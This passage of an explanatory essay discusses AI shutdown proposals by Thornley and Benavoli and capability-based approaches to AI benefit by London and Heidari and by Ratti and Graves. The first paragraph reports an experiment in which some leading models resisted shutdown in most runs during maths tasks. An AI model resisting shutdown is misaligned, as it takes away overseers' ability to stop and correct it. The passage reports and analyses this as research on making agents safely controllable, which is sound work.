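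Whether the tax is worth accepting depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen leading models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while solving maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions. This suggests that instructions usually work on current models in a simple task. Thornley intends his proposal as a backup for agents that have not learned to do what people want, and the experiment provides little evidence about those agents.

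Benavoli and colleagues would handle shutdown by giving up continuity instead of completeness. Their agent first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. A large fixed bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough, because the benefits of enough tasks could outweigh it. The agent's ranking has no gap between obeying and disobeying, and the agent can still work normally when nobody has asked it to stop.

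Absolute priorities handle small risks poorly. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that may never drive, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this problem. But if the agent can never be certain of receiving the instruction, it may neglect its task to make tiny reductions in the risk of missing it.

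### Proposals based on capabilities

Some proposals for AI use the capability approach directly. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) define what it means for an AI system to benefit someone. They give each life a separate score for how well it serves each of the person's goals, rather than a single value. One life is better than another only if it dominates the other on these scores.

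They then set two conditions that any acceptable interaction with an AI system must meet:

1. If the person can already reach a minimum level of every basic capability, such as health and practical reason, the interaction must leave at least one way to do so.
2. For each of the person's maximal lives, the interaction must leave available a life that is at least as good.

Suppose a person with two goals, nourishment and public life, can choose between A and B. An AI system could change her options to A+ = (4.1, 1) and C = (1, 1). A maximizer that values her options by the best life among them, with r = 0.35, would count this as an improvement, because A+ is worth 2.435 and A is worth 2.4. The change violates London and Heidari's second condition, because neither A+ nor C is at least as good as B for public life. Replacing A with A+ and keeping B would satisfy the condition.

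The condition therefore protects people who have good reason to choose B, but it is very strict. Suppose the system could change her options to (10, 1) and (1, 1.99). At every weight in Sen's range, (10, 1) is better than both A and B, but the second condition forbids the change because neither new life has a public-life score of at least 2. Using a range of weights would permit the change, but London and Heidari would then have to justify the range.

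London and Heidari say they don't currently intend their conditions for automatic use, which they expect to raise serious technical and ethical problems. They mean the conditions to give developers and ethicists a common vocabulary. Applying the conditions requires knowing a person's considered goals, which London and Heidari distinguish from the preferences behind everyday choices. A record of clicks or forced comparisons may not reveal those goals.

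Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, avoid weights in a different way. They start from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which she does not allow to be traded off against one another. They work through only health, and ask what a person needs to benefit from an AI tool.

One of their examples is an algorithm that used spending on health care to predict medical need. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because spending is a poor measure of need for people who have trouble getting care. Another is a programme that sends meals to people with diabetes, which may not help people without a freezer or microwave.

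Ratti and Graves turn this approach into a four-step audit. Developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the parts that involve assumptions about users' circumstances. Ethicists or social scientists then assess those parts and discuss possible changes with the developers. The audit could reveal problems that an overall accuracy score would miss, but it doesn't give an AI system anything to maximize. In the meal programme, someone still has to weigh the benefits to participants against the programme's costs and compare it with cheaper options such as nutritional advice.

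Edelman and colleagues propose representing people's values together with the reasons for them, because a preference alone doesn't show whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. They describe this work as still mostly theoretical. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which cites both Sen and Nussbaum, comes closer to what a maximizer needs by proposing an objective based on human empowerment. But giving each outcome a single number requires deciding how to weigh gains in one ability against losses in another, or gains for one person against losses for someone else.

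London and Heidari's conditions might be more useful as limits on a maximizer than as its objective. An assistant could reject every change that removes a maximal life without an adequate replacement, then use a single weight to choose among the remaining changes. In the example, it would add A+ only if the person could still choose B. The weight would then affect which improvements she gets, but not whether she keeps B. This works if an acceptable change is available or the assistant can leave things as they are. If a budget cut forces the removal of either A or B, every available action violates the second condition, and the assistant must again compare A with B.
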